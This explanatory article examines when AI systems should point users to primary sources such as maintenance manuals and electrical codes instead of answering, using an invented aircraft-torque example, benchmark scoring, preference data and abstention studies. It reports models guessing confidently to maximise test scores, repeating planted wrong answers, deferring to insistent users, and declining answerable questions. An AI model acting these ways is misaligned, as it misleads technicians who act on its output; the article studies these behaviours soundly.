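# How users act on AI answers that point to primary sources instead of answering in full in high-stakes work

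## What it means for an AI to point to the source instead of answering

An AI system may respond to a technical question by answering it or by directing the user to the document that governs the job. That document, the *primary source* for the task, can be a maintenance manual, an electrical code, a drug label or a statute. A reply that sends the user there in place of a full answer is a *deferral*. A deferral protects people only if the user opens the document, finds the right passage and follows it, though deferring can seem careful in itself when a wrong number could hurt someone. The subject is only partly about AI, since people were misreading manuals, or failing to find them, long before chatbots existed.

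### One bolt, five replies

Take a technician who is refitting a bracket on a light aircraft and asks an AI system how tight one of the bolts should be. The answer is a torque, the twisting force on the wrench, in newton metres (Nm). Suppose the figure the system would give is 38 Nm. That number is invented, as are the task and revision numbers below, and nobody should tighten anything to it. The system could reply in five ways:

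- A *full answer* gives everything the user needs to act, stated without reservation: "Tighten it to 38 Nm." The technician sets the wrench and gets on with the job.
- A *caveated answer* gives an answer together with a warning or a statement of doubt: "Probably 38 Nm, but I could be wrong, so check." The technician has to decide how seriously to take the warning, with a usable number already in view.
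- A *sourced answer* gives an answer together with the passage, page or link it rests on: "38 Nm, from task 55-10-04, step 6, revision 12 of the manual." The technician can compare the two, or not bother.
- A *deferral* gives no number: "That depends on the aircraft's serial number. See task 55-10-04 in the current manual." The technician has nothing to set the wrench to until the manual is open.
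- A bare *abstention* gives no number and no directions: "I can't help with torque values." The technician is back where they started.

(Strictly, an abstention is any reply without an answer, so a deferral is an abstention that comes with directions.)

Real replies can be harder to classify. "38 Nm, but always consult the manual" sounds like a deferral, but it is a caveated answer because the technician can act on it without consulting anything. Deferrals also vary a lot in quality. "Check the manual" and "see task 55-10-04" both leave out the number, but they have very different *lookup costs*, meaning the time, effort and money it takes to find and read the right passage.

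Later sections use two rates that are easy to confuse. The *checking rate* is the share of users who compare the AI's answer with a source before acting. The *follow-through rate* is the share who open and use the source when the AI points to it instead of answering. Users who check already have an answer and are deciding whether to doubt it, while those who follow through don't have one yet, so there's no particular reason to expect the two rates to match.

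### The chain behind a deferral

The deferral works only if the technician accepts it (rather than rephrasing the question until the AI gives a number, or trying another chatbot), has access to the manual, finds the passage, reads it correctly, and does what it prescribes. Even if each step is fairly reliable, the whole process can be fairly unreliable. For example, if each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 59% of the time. The 90% figure is made up, and the steps surely aren't independent, since someone with the manual open on the bench is probably also good at finding things in it.

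A user who is pointed to a source may not be able to get it. In 2010 an inspector at an Ohio maintenance company described such a problem to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. An old aircraft needed a repair that the manufacturer's current manual no longer covered, perhaps because the design had changed, and the older manual that did cover it was no longer available. In the FAA's *Request for Legal Interpretation of the Phrase "Current Manufacturer's Maintenance Manual"*, the agency's lawyers suggested consulting the manufacturer, an FAA circular of generally acceptable repair methods, or the FAA itself. A chatbot that told this inspector to consult the manual would not have helped, because he was asking what to use when no available manual covered the repair.

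Finding the right passage can be slow even when the user has the manual. Jo (2025), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, describes manuals that often exceed tens of thousands of pages, with "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal" in different branches of the index. Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline estimated that a typical lookup takes them about six minutes and took about fifteen in their junior years.

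A user who finds the right source still has to read it correctly. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts a crash that killed both pilots of an airliner-type aircraft after mechanics replaced a cable in the elevator trim, which helps hold the nose up or down, in a way that made the trim work backwards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, listed an erroneous drawing in the maintenance manual among the factors. In AviationPros' *When the Maintenance Manual is Wrong*, a former NTSB investigator discusses what appears to be the same accident. The written instructions were technically correct but hard to follow, so the mechanics went by the drawing. They had accepted that they needed the manual, obtained it and found the right page, but they still made the error. The drawing had been wrong for decades, and the investigator guesses that earlier mechanics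 had worked around it without getting it changed.

### Why a document gets to decide

A mechanic can't tell the right torque by looking at a bolt. GAJSC (2018), a US government and industry group on light-aircraft safety, explains that an engineer chooses each fastener for the vibration, loads, pressures and temperatures it will meet, then specifies a torque and lubricant for it. The specification may differ from what a mechanic is used to. If the torque is wrong, threads strip, hardware works loose or the fastener fails. A safety alert from the NTSB (2016) describes an engine that had been insufficiently torqued during work 19 days before an accident, which let the bearings move and led the crankshaft to fail. Mechanics get the engineer's decision from the manual and usually have no way to work it out themselves.

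The document also has legal force. The eCFR's *Performance rules (general)*, section 43.13(a) of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone maintaining an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or its Instructions for Continued Airworthiness (the manufacturer's upkeep instructions), "or other methods, techniques, and practices acceptable to the Administrator", the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AviationPros' *Follow the manual* describes a technician who had not used a torque wrench and whose work preceded an accident. The FAA charged the technician under this section, and a judge upheld the suspension of the technician's certificate.

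The requirement to use a "current" manual is less strict than it sounds. In *Legal Interpretation of "Current" as it Applies to Maintenance Manuals*, a memorandum from the FAA's lawyers on wording that still stands, Averman (2010) concluded that a mechanic can in many cases work from an earlier version. To prove a violation, the FAA would have to show why that version was unacceptable. A repair station has less latitude when it works for an airline with its own continuous maintenance programme, because it must follow that programme. The governing document therefore depends partly on the customer, and someone asking about one bolt will rarely mention who that is.

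The International Code Council, a US body that writes model building codes, updates them every three years. A model code has no legal force until a state or city passes a law that adopts a particular edition by reference. That law prints the legislators' changes in full but doesn't reprint the model code. A builder may therefore need both the model code and the local amendments, and someone who reads only the model code can be confident and wrong.

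### How a remembered value goes wrong

A new *edition* replaces an entire code, a *revision* updates an existing manual, and a *local amendment* is a change that one state or city makes for itself. After any of these changes, a person or language model that learned the old text correctly can be wrong.

Location alone can keep a question from having a single answer, as with "how deep do footings go in Minnesota?" The state rule *Footing Depth for Frost Protection* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2015) sets the minimum depth of a building's footings at five feet in some counties and three and a half feet in others, unless a soil engineer determines otherwise. Justia's copy of the rule, current to September 2024, has the same figures. A builder who goes from a job in Chisago County to one in Pine County has to dig another foot and a half.

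New editions of a code can cause subtler errors, because an old figure may become wrong in one calculation and stay right in another. Electricians using the National Electrical Code, the model code for wiring in the United States, long estimated a home's general lighting load at 3 volt-amperes per square foot. According to Austin's *Changes to Dwelling Unit Calculations in the 2026 NEC*, the 2026 edition lowers the figure to 2 and moves the section from 220.41 to 120.41. For a 5,000-square-foot house, the calculated load drops from 62.5 amperes to 42. But the new edition keeps the 3 for calculating how many branch circuits the house needs, so that the lower load figure doesn't leave people with too few circuits. If a model learned mostly from text written before 2026, its training data presumably contains the 3 far more often than the 2, and under the old section number.

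Whether the 2026 National Electrical Code applies depends on the place and sometimes the date. Morris (2026), in *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*, counted 19 states on the 2023 edition in September 2026 and six on the 2026 edition. Wisconsin had just moved from the 2017 edition to the 2023. Oklahoma's binding edition changed every September from 2021 to 2023, according to the State of Oklahoma's *National Electrical Code Adoptions*. Arizona has no statewide edition, and each municipality adopts and amends its own (Mike Holt, *NEC Adoption List*). In Houston, the 2026 edition applies to permit applications submitted on or after September 1, 2026 (Houston Permitting Center, *2026 National Electrical Code Effective September 1, 2026*). Building codes vary just as much. The International Code Council's *International Codes-Adoption by State* (2026) lists a different edition of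 the main building code for each of West Virginia, Wisconsin and Wyoming, and a 1964 code for American Samoa.

Sometimes the primary source is wrong. The maintenance manual for the Diamond DA 62, a small twin-engined aeroplane, at first gave a standard torque for the bolts that attach the horizontal stabilizer (the fixed surface at the tail), although the design called for a higher one. Diamond corrected the manual, but any mechanic who had followed the earlier text would have left the bolts too loose. The FAA warned in a Federal Register rule (2024) that the stabilizer could eventually separate from the aircraft. It ordered a check of maintenance records for an estimated 86 US aircraft. If the records showed a torque other than 45 Nm, or none at all, the bolts had to be re-tightened to 45 Nm before further flight.

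The instructions for Leonardo's A109 and A119 helicopters similarly gave incorrect torques for nuts on the swashplate assembly, which is part of the main rotor's controls. *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0131* (2025), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, bars mechanics from using the faulty instructions to reinstall the assembly. For the A109E, these are revision 21 or earlier of the relevant paragraph. An AI answer that quoted revision 21 word for word would be faithful to its source but give a torque that no one may use. An answer that only pointed to "the manual" would be no better for a technician whose copy is out of date.

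### Overreliance and its opposite

*Overreliance* is acting on AI output that is wrong. A technician overrelies if the system gives 38 Nm, the correct torque is 52 (also invented), and the technician tightens the bolt to 38. Automation researchers call the resulting mistake a *commission error*, meaning one made by following wrong advice from an automated aid. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. Trust contributes to it, but so do deadlines and workload. A technician can sincerely say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable, then set the wrench to 38 because the aircraft is due out in an hour. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

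The opposite failure is ignoring good advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues call underreliance, or "disuse". One form is *algorithm aversion*, in which people disregard accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. If 38 Nm was right and the technician used a half-remembered 30 instead, they tightened the bolt to the wrong torque, just as in the first case. Looking up the 38 before using it is not underreliance, because a technician who finds a match still acts on the right value.

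When an AI defers to a source, it leaves the user no number to overrely on. But "open the manual" is itself advice, usually good, and a technician who guesses instead has ignored it. This failure won't show up in a study that only counts how often people accept wrong answers.

### The case for answering and the case for deferring

The argument for a full answer depends on what the technician would otherwise do. If the manual is fifteen minutes away or unavailable, the realistic alternative may be a guess, and a number from the system that is right most of the time could well be better. Looking up values the system already had right also takes time from the rest of the job. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe and that the risks of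 too much caution are as real as the risks of harm. This is a general principle, not a finding about torque values, but it does mean that deferring to the manual can't be assumed to have no downside.

One argument for deferring to the source is that the question may leave out facts the answer depends on, such as the serial number, the revision, the county or the date on a permit application. Without those facts, even a fluent reply is a guess. The system could ask for them, which helps if the technician knows the answers and the system has the right edition of the manual. The manual page also includes details the technician may not have thought to ask about, such as the lubricant. The NTSB (2013) advises mechanics always to refer to up-to-date instructions, with no exception for jobs they know well.

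One argument is sound for a user who has no manual, and the other for a user who has it within reach. Which reply does less expected harm depends on how common each kind of user is and how often the system is right. The Diamond bolts illustrate another advantage of the document, which is that its errors can be traced and corrected. The manual was wrong, but regulators could list the affected serial numbers, send owners to their records and have the bolts re-tightened. People who got a wrong torque value from a chatbot receive no comparable notice.

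## Why models answer in full and when they defer

Whether the model answers the technician's question about the bolt with a torque or defers by giving a task number depends largely on how the developer trained it. Several parts of that training favour giving the torque. The tests that developers use to compare models mostly give points for right answers and none for deferrals, and people who vote between two replies seldom pick the one that declines. In their rules about doubt and professional advice, developers ask for more caution, but they ask for a deferral less often than one might expect.

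### How test scores reward a guess

A language model first learns to imitate a very large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why this stage produces errors even if everything in the text is true. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn. Others, such as birthdays, don't, so the model has to memorise them one at a time. After this stage, the model's error rate on facts without a pattern should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

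The torque for one bolt on one aircraft is probably more like a birthday, which is an arbitrary fact, than a spelling rule, which a model can learn as a pattern. Common bolts have standard torques, so a model can do better than chance, but a standard value in the wrong place is also easy to believe. The Diamond manual contained this error.

Developers then train the model further, and could teach it to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that test scoring discourages this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a 30% chance of being right about the bolt, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance is above zero. Answering "See task 55-10-04" also earns nothing, even if it is the right task,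 because the answer key contains a number.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score below a passable reply that contains invented facts. Retrieval-augmented generation doesn't change the incentive, because a model that searches its documents and finds nothing useful still gains by guessing.

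### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to write a *confidence target* into each test question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the arithmetic takes two lines:

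Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right that the bolt takes 38 Nm. With a confidence target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). Answering then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and answering loses a point on average, so the model should abstain. With a target of zero, there is no penalty, as in ordinary scoring, so any guess is worth making.

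Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers for years. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and stating openly how confident a model should be before it answers. The paper argues that a separate test for invented facts would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. It concedes that the ideal penalty would match the real harm of a mistake, which varies too much between tasks and users for a general benchmark to capture.

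This shows that a model trained purely to maximise such scores would guess. The paper doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's products comes from benchmarks, and developers also train for things that no leaderboard counts. The scoring scheme treats every deferral as "I don't know" and gives it zero. But a technician with the manual on the bench would find a correct task number very useful and would waste time on an invented one. A test meant to encourage good deferrals would have to grade the reference too.

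### What people vote for

Developers train models partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they chose. If people dislike being told to look something up, the model will presumably learn to refer users to sources less often.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models, give some idea of which replies people dislike. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and used it to sort the replies in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Normal replies won 36% of the time (less than half, presumably because of ties), and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Technical refusals, Pasch's term for replies where the model lacked an ability or some information, won 16% overall and 13%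 when the other reply was a normal one. The 13% is probably the most relevant figure here because a deferral about a bolt is closest to a technical refusal, although few of the prompts are likely to have been about maintenance.

People usually vote for the reply they like without having acted on it. A visitor who prefers "38 Nm" to "see task 55-10-04" loses nothing if 38 is wrong, and may never find out. Participants in the controlled study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer" (2026)* were also less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers. Pasch found that voters judged detailed refusals that engaged with the prompt less harshly, which suggests that a model would lose fewer votes by naming the task than by replying only "check the manual".

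The prompts that models refuse also differ from the ones they answer, and Pasch's comparison doesn't adjust for that. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by using logs of real conversations to compare how often users sent another message after a model refused a prompt and after the same model answered a nearly identical one. Both outcomes occur because models choose their words partly at random. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the rate at which users sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The biggest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, while the estimate for GPT-4.1-mini was close to zero.

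Kireyev used only prompts that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, and the models are old, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to torque questions. The way the study measured engagement is more relevant here. A technician who reads "see task 55-10-04", closes the chat and opens the manual would count as disengaged, even though they followed the deferral correctly. A company that tuned its model to keep people chatting would therefore be training it against successful deferrals.

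Developers sometimes use a language model instead of human voters to judge replies. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that these AI judges rated ethical refusals considerably higher than people did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Switching to AI judges would therefore do little to raise the rating of a reply that declines because the serial number is missing.

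Preference training can push models towards confident errors, but Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it also reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Human raters can often recognise these mistakes, but usually not a wrong torque value.

In at least one public case, complaints about caution changed a product. A March 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then a model in ChatGPT, that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI attributed the change to user feedback. It didn't say how many caveats it removed, and many may have been useless. The update was also meant to make answers more accurate, so it didn't simply trade safety for smoother answers.

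### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. On legal, medical and financial matters, the models should give people information without "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and add a short disclaimer. This rule is from the October 2025 version, which later versions have replaced.

The examples show that OpenAI's rule is mostly a request for caveated answers. When a user asks why they get dizzy on standing up, OpenAI approves of a reply that explains the likely cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and when to see a doctor. It disapproves of the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension." When another user asks whether to buy a stock, OpenAI disapproves of a reply in which the model says it isn't a licensed adviser and offers nothing useful. The rule covers "sensitive or important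 topics", with law, medicine and finance as examples. It doesn't mention aircraft maintenance or wiring, so it may or may not cover a question about a torque value.

When a question leaves something out, OpenAI asks the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Usually the model should attempt an answer and state what it assumed. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should list those in Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. But if a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI wants the model to ask for the name on the label rather than guess ibuprofen or just say "I can't answer that."

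The bolt question without a serial number seems much closer to the pill bottle case, because a wrong guess could have serious consequences and one more detail may settle the answer. Before asking the user for that detail, the model is supposed to look for it in the context or in trusted sources, such as files it can search. A model with access to the current manual could find the passage and give a sourced answer, so it would have little reason to send the technician to the manual without one.

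OpenAI has revised the document several times since. The August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the company's release notes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole text around five values, including honesty and reducing harm. Models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, saying that the form of a reply should follow each user's preferences (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) has the fullest account). It is unclear how this affects caution. A technician who has complained about warnings might get fewer of them, even when one is important. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi judged the new version similar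 to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's constitution also says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, so a model has to justify caution. Neither company's rules treat sending people elsewhere as the default for difficult questions.

The legal documents are stricter, but they are addressed to the user. OpenAI's usage policy, as quoted in techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, forbids using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. Under its terms of use, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026), users should not treat the output as their sole source of professional advice and are responsible for judging its accuracy. These terms are compatible with a reply that just gives the torque, because they leave the checking to the technician, who has quite possibly never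 read them.

The models' behavior can also differ from the rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. CNA reports that in October 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

### How often models abstain

Models differ widely in how often they abstain, even on the same kind of question. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, November 2026) tested four open-weight models. For each model, the study selected hard research questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory, then asked them again with different passages of text attached. Most runs also included the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation. The table gives the share of replies in which each model said it couldn't answer.

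| Model | No passages | Related passages without the answer | Some of the evidence, without the answer | Passages containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.0% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All four models nearly always answered when the passages they were given contained the answer. When the passages were related but didn't contain it, Gemma abstained more than half the time and Nemotron almost never did. If two companies built the same tool for searching technical manuals on these two models, and a search for a torque value returned the wrong page, the Gemma tool would often abstain and the Nemotron tool would give a value anyway.

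The first column is the most worrying for anyone who asks a chatbot a question without giving it a document. The questions were chosen because the models had already answered them wrong from memory, so abstaining would usually have been the better reply, yet three of the four models abstained less than 10% of the time. Because of that selection, these aren't rates for ordinary use. The earlier wrong answer was also always present in this column, which made repeating it easier. The researchers tested no commercial chatbots, and the leading ones may behave quite differently.

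### Abstention and internal confidence

A confidence target can work only if a model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models have such an estimate and act on it. They gave four models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, a thousand factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. They calculated each model's confidence in its choice from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models it was "better to be safe than sorry".

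Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. The researchers fitted a curve relating the two to find an implicit threshold, the confidence level at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the alternatives they tried, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. The models' stated confidence, elicited separately, also helped predict abstention, although it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

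To test whether confidence affects abstention, the team altered Gemma's internal activity directly. They averaged its activity separately over 25 questions it had answered confidently and 25 it had answered with little confidence, all of them correctly, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a small amount of that difference while the model worked on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The team defined "confident" as a large gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so the adjustment may have worked partly by suppressing the abstain option directly. From their own analysis, the researchers attribute most of the effect to confidence moving between the options, and much less to a change in the rule for choosing.

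In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and varied that threshold. The models used their confidence to follow the instruction, which is encouraging for the proposal from Kalai and colleagues, since a confidence target is a similar instruction. But the result isn't general. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions even when invited to, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

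Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a model's knowledge is outdated. A model would probably assign high confidence to the old lighting-load figure of 3 volt-amperes per square foot and give it to an electrician working under the 2026 code without any sign of doubt. Abstaining when confidence is low helps much more with facts the model barely learned than with facts it learned thoroughly but that have since changed.

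### The effect of what has already been said

A model can also answer or abstain on the same question depending on the conversation around it. Pagadala and colleagues varied how the earlier wrong answer appeared. The model had apparently stated it as a fact ("The answer is...") or offered it as a hesitant guess, or the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm.

The models abstained less often when a confident wrong answer had been planted earlier in the chat. When they were given related passages that lacked the right answer, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points compared with no earlier answer, and gpt-oss's fell by 6.7. Of the 383 such questions on which Gemma had abstained with no earlier answer, it still abstained on 190 after the wrong answer was planted, but repeated that answer on 160. A chatbot that has already written "38 Nm" in a chat with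 the technician may therefore be less likely to abstain when the question comes up again.

An insistent user had the opposite effect on two of the models. Abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, while Gemma's barely changed and Nemotron's stayed near zero. These results can't be attributed to wording alone, because the insistent version also changed who was speaking and what they were asking for. A model that replies "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining, and it may be responding to the request for confirmation as much as to the pressure. Comparing the hesitant guess with the confident answer is a better test of wording, since the model is the apparent speaker in both. With related passages, and counting only replies that committed to an answer, the models repeated the wrong answer 58.6% of the time after the hesitant version and 81.8% after the confident one.

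More abstention did not always mean more caution. When the passages contained the right answer, an insistent user lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4% and raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3%. These results suggest that a technician who pasted in the correct manual page but insisted on a misremembered torque could get the answer "cannot be determined" even though the correct torque was on the page. Nemotron more often agreed with the user, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3%.

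These results come from models that were given passages and had no search tools. In a smaller experiment, the researchers let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves and put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of attempts, depending on the model and on whether the conversation already contained a wrong answer. Even when given the decisive passage at the start, Nemotron used up its 20 rounds of searching in 19 of 51 attempts and returned no answer. A user might mistake that empty reply for caution.

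## When deferring reduces expected harm

Simple arithmetic shows how often people would have to follow a deferral to a primary source for it to do less harm than a full answer. All the inputs are illustrative.

### The break-even follow-through rate

The comparison needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI's answer is right.
- *q* is the chance that the user gets it right without the AI or the source.
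- *v* is the checking rate.
- *f* is the follow-through rate.
- *c* is the lookup cost.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong action, in the same units as *c*.

We assume for now that the source is right, that anyone who opens it follows it, and that checking an answer against it catches every error.

After a full answer, a share *v* of users check and pay *c*. The loss *L* occurs only when the answer is wrong and the user doesn't check, so the average cost is:

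Full answer = (1 − p)(1 − v)L + vc

After a deferral, a share *f* of users pay *c* and get the right value. The rest go by memory and are wrong with probability 1 − q:

Deferral = fc + (1 − f)(1 − q)L

Setting the two equal and solving for *f* gives the break-even follow-through rate:

Break-even f = [(1 − q)L − (1 − p)(1 − v)L − vc] / [(1 − q)L − c]

Above this rate, deferring costs less. (This requires *c* to be smaller than (1 − q)L. Otherwise the lookup costs more than the mistakes it prevents.)

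Let the loss from a lookup be c = 1 and the loss from a wrong torque value be L = 1000. If a lookup takes six minutes, a wrong value is as bad as losing 100 hours of work. Suppose 10% of users check a full answer, and a user without help is right 70% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 = 45.1 for a full answer and 300 for going by memory. Pointing to the source then breaks even with answering in full when (300 − 45.1) / (300 − 1), or about 85%, of users look it up.

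| Case | p | q | v | Cost of answering | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, full answer | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 45.1 | 85% |
| Less accurate AI, full answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 180.1 | 40% |
| Accurate AI, experienced user | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 45.1 | 10% |
| Accurate AI, sourced answer | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25.5 | 92% |

In the experienced user's case, the break-even rate equals the checking rate, as it does whenever *p* and *q* are equal. People who don't open the manual are then equally likely to be wrong after either reply, so the better reply is the one that gets more people to open it. If users are much more accurate than the AI, deferring can be the better reply even if nobody opens the manual, because they don't see the AI's wrong number.

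The sourced answer has an expected harm of 25.5, compared with 45.1 for the plain full answer, because more users catch the errors. This relies on the large assumption that adding a source raises the share of users who check from 10% to 50%. If a sourced answer did raise checking that much, 92% of these users would need to open the manual for a deferral to match its expected harm.

Higher stakes hardly change any of this. If *L* rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the break-even rate in the first row stays at about 85%, because a wrong action does more harm after either reply. The danger of a mistake is a good reason to want technicians to open the manual, but it favours deferring only if deferring gets enough of them to do so.

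### Chow's rule

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the modern form, which assigns a loss of 0 to a right decision, 1 to a wrong one and a fixed amount *c* below 0.5 to declining. The classifier should decide only if its most likely label has a probability above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, for example, that probability must be above 80%.

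The same rule comes out of the formulas above if everyone follows the deferral. With f = 1, deferring costs just *c*, and a full answer is cheaper when:

(1 − p)(1 − v)L + vc < c

This simplifies to p > 1 − c/L, which is Chow's rule with the loss scaled to *L* instead of 1. The condition no longer depends on the checking rate or on the user's own ability *q*, which doesn't matter here because nobody relies on memory.

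If deferring carries a loss of c = 1 and a wrong answer a loss of L = 1000, the AI should answer only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. At 95% it should defer, and if every technician then opens the manual, the expected loss is 1, compared with 45.1 for a full answer. But if only half of them open it, the expected loss is 150.5, more than three times that of the full answer. A fixed loss for deferring makes sense in a factory that sends every rejected item to an inspector, but a chatbot user may guess instead of checking the source.

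The calculation should replace the fixed harm assigned to deferring with the full expected harm, including harm from users who don't follow the pointer to the source. If half of users follow it and the other inputs stay the same, the AI should answer whenever it is more than about 83% likely to be right, rather than 99.9%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a more general version of this problem. In their model, a person follows an algorithm's recommendation with some probability, the "adherence level", and otherwise sticks to their usual practice. They prove that at any adherence level below 100%, the advice that would be best if always followed can do worse than no advice, by an arbitrarily large margin. In one example, the first recommended step leads to an unfamiliar situation that the person's usual practice handles badly, so anyone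 who follows the advice less than 95% of the time would do better to ignore it.

A deferral can go wrong in a similar way if the user follows only part of the manual. Lubricated threads need less torque than dry ones, so a technician who applies the lubricant the manual specifies but uses a dry-thread torque from memory may overtighten the bolt. The formulas above leave this out because they cover only users who follow the manual completely or not at all.

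Any such threshold, like a confidence target, needs a decent estimate of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and the errors in language models' estimates can be very large. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence on a set of very hard exam questions. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 84 percentage points.

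Wang and colleagues told models that a wrong answer would be penalized by up to 100 times the reward for a right one. This is essentially another way of setting a confidence target, and the best policy would have been to abstain often, but the models almost never did. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found that other models could follow a stated confidence threshold. Applying a threshold may be easier for a model than working one out from a penalty. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, scores improved but remained below zero, the score for always abstaining, on the hardest questions.

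### What a deferral does to the user's own judgment

So far we have assumed that *q* is the same whether the AI defers or is absent. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They had 259 clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decide how to treat them. On the conditions where the AI was usually wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the AI instead displayed "the model defers to you", they chose correctly 55% of the time.

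The gap between 55% and 62% could be chance, but the kind of error clearly changed. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time after a deferral, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have read the deferral as a "no", although they had all ticked a box confirming that it expressed no opinion about the patient.

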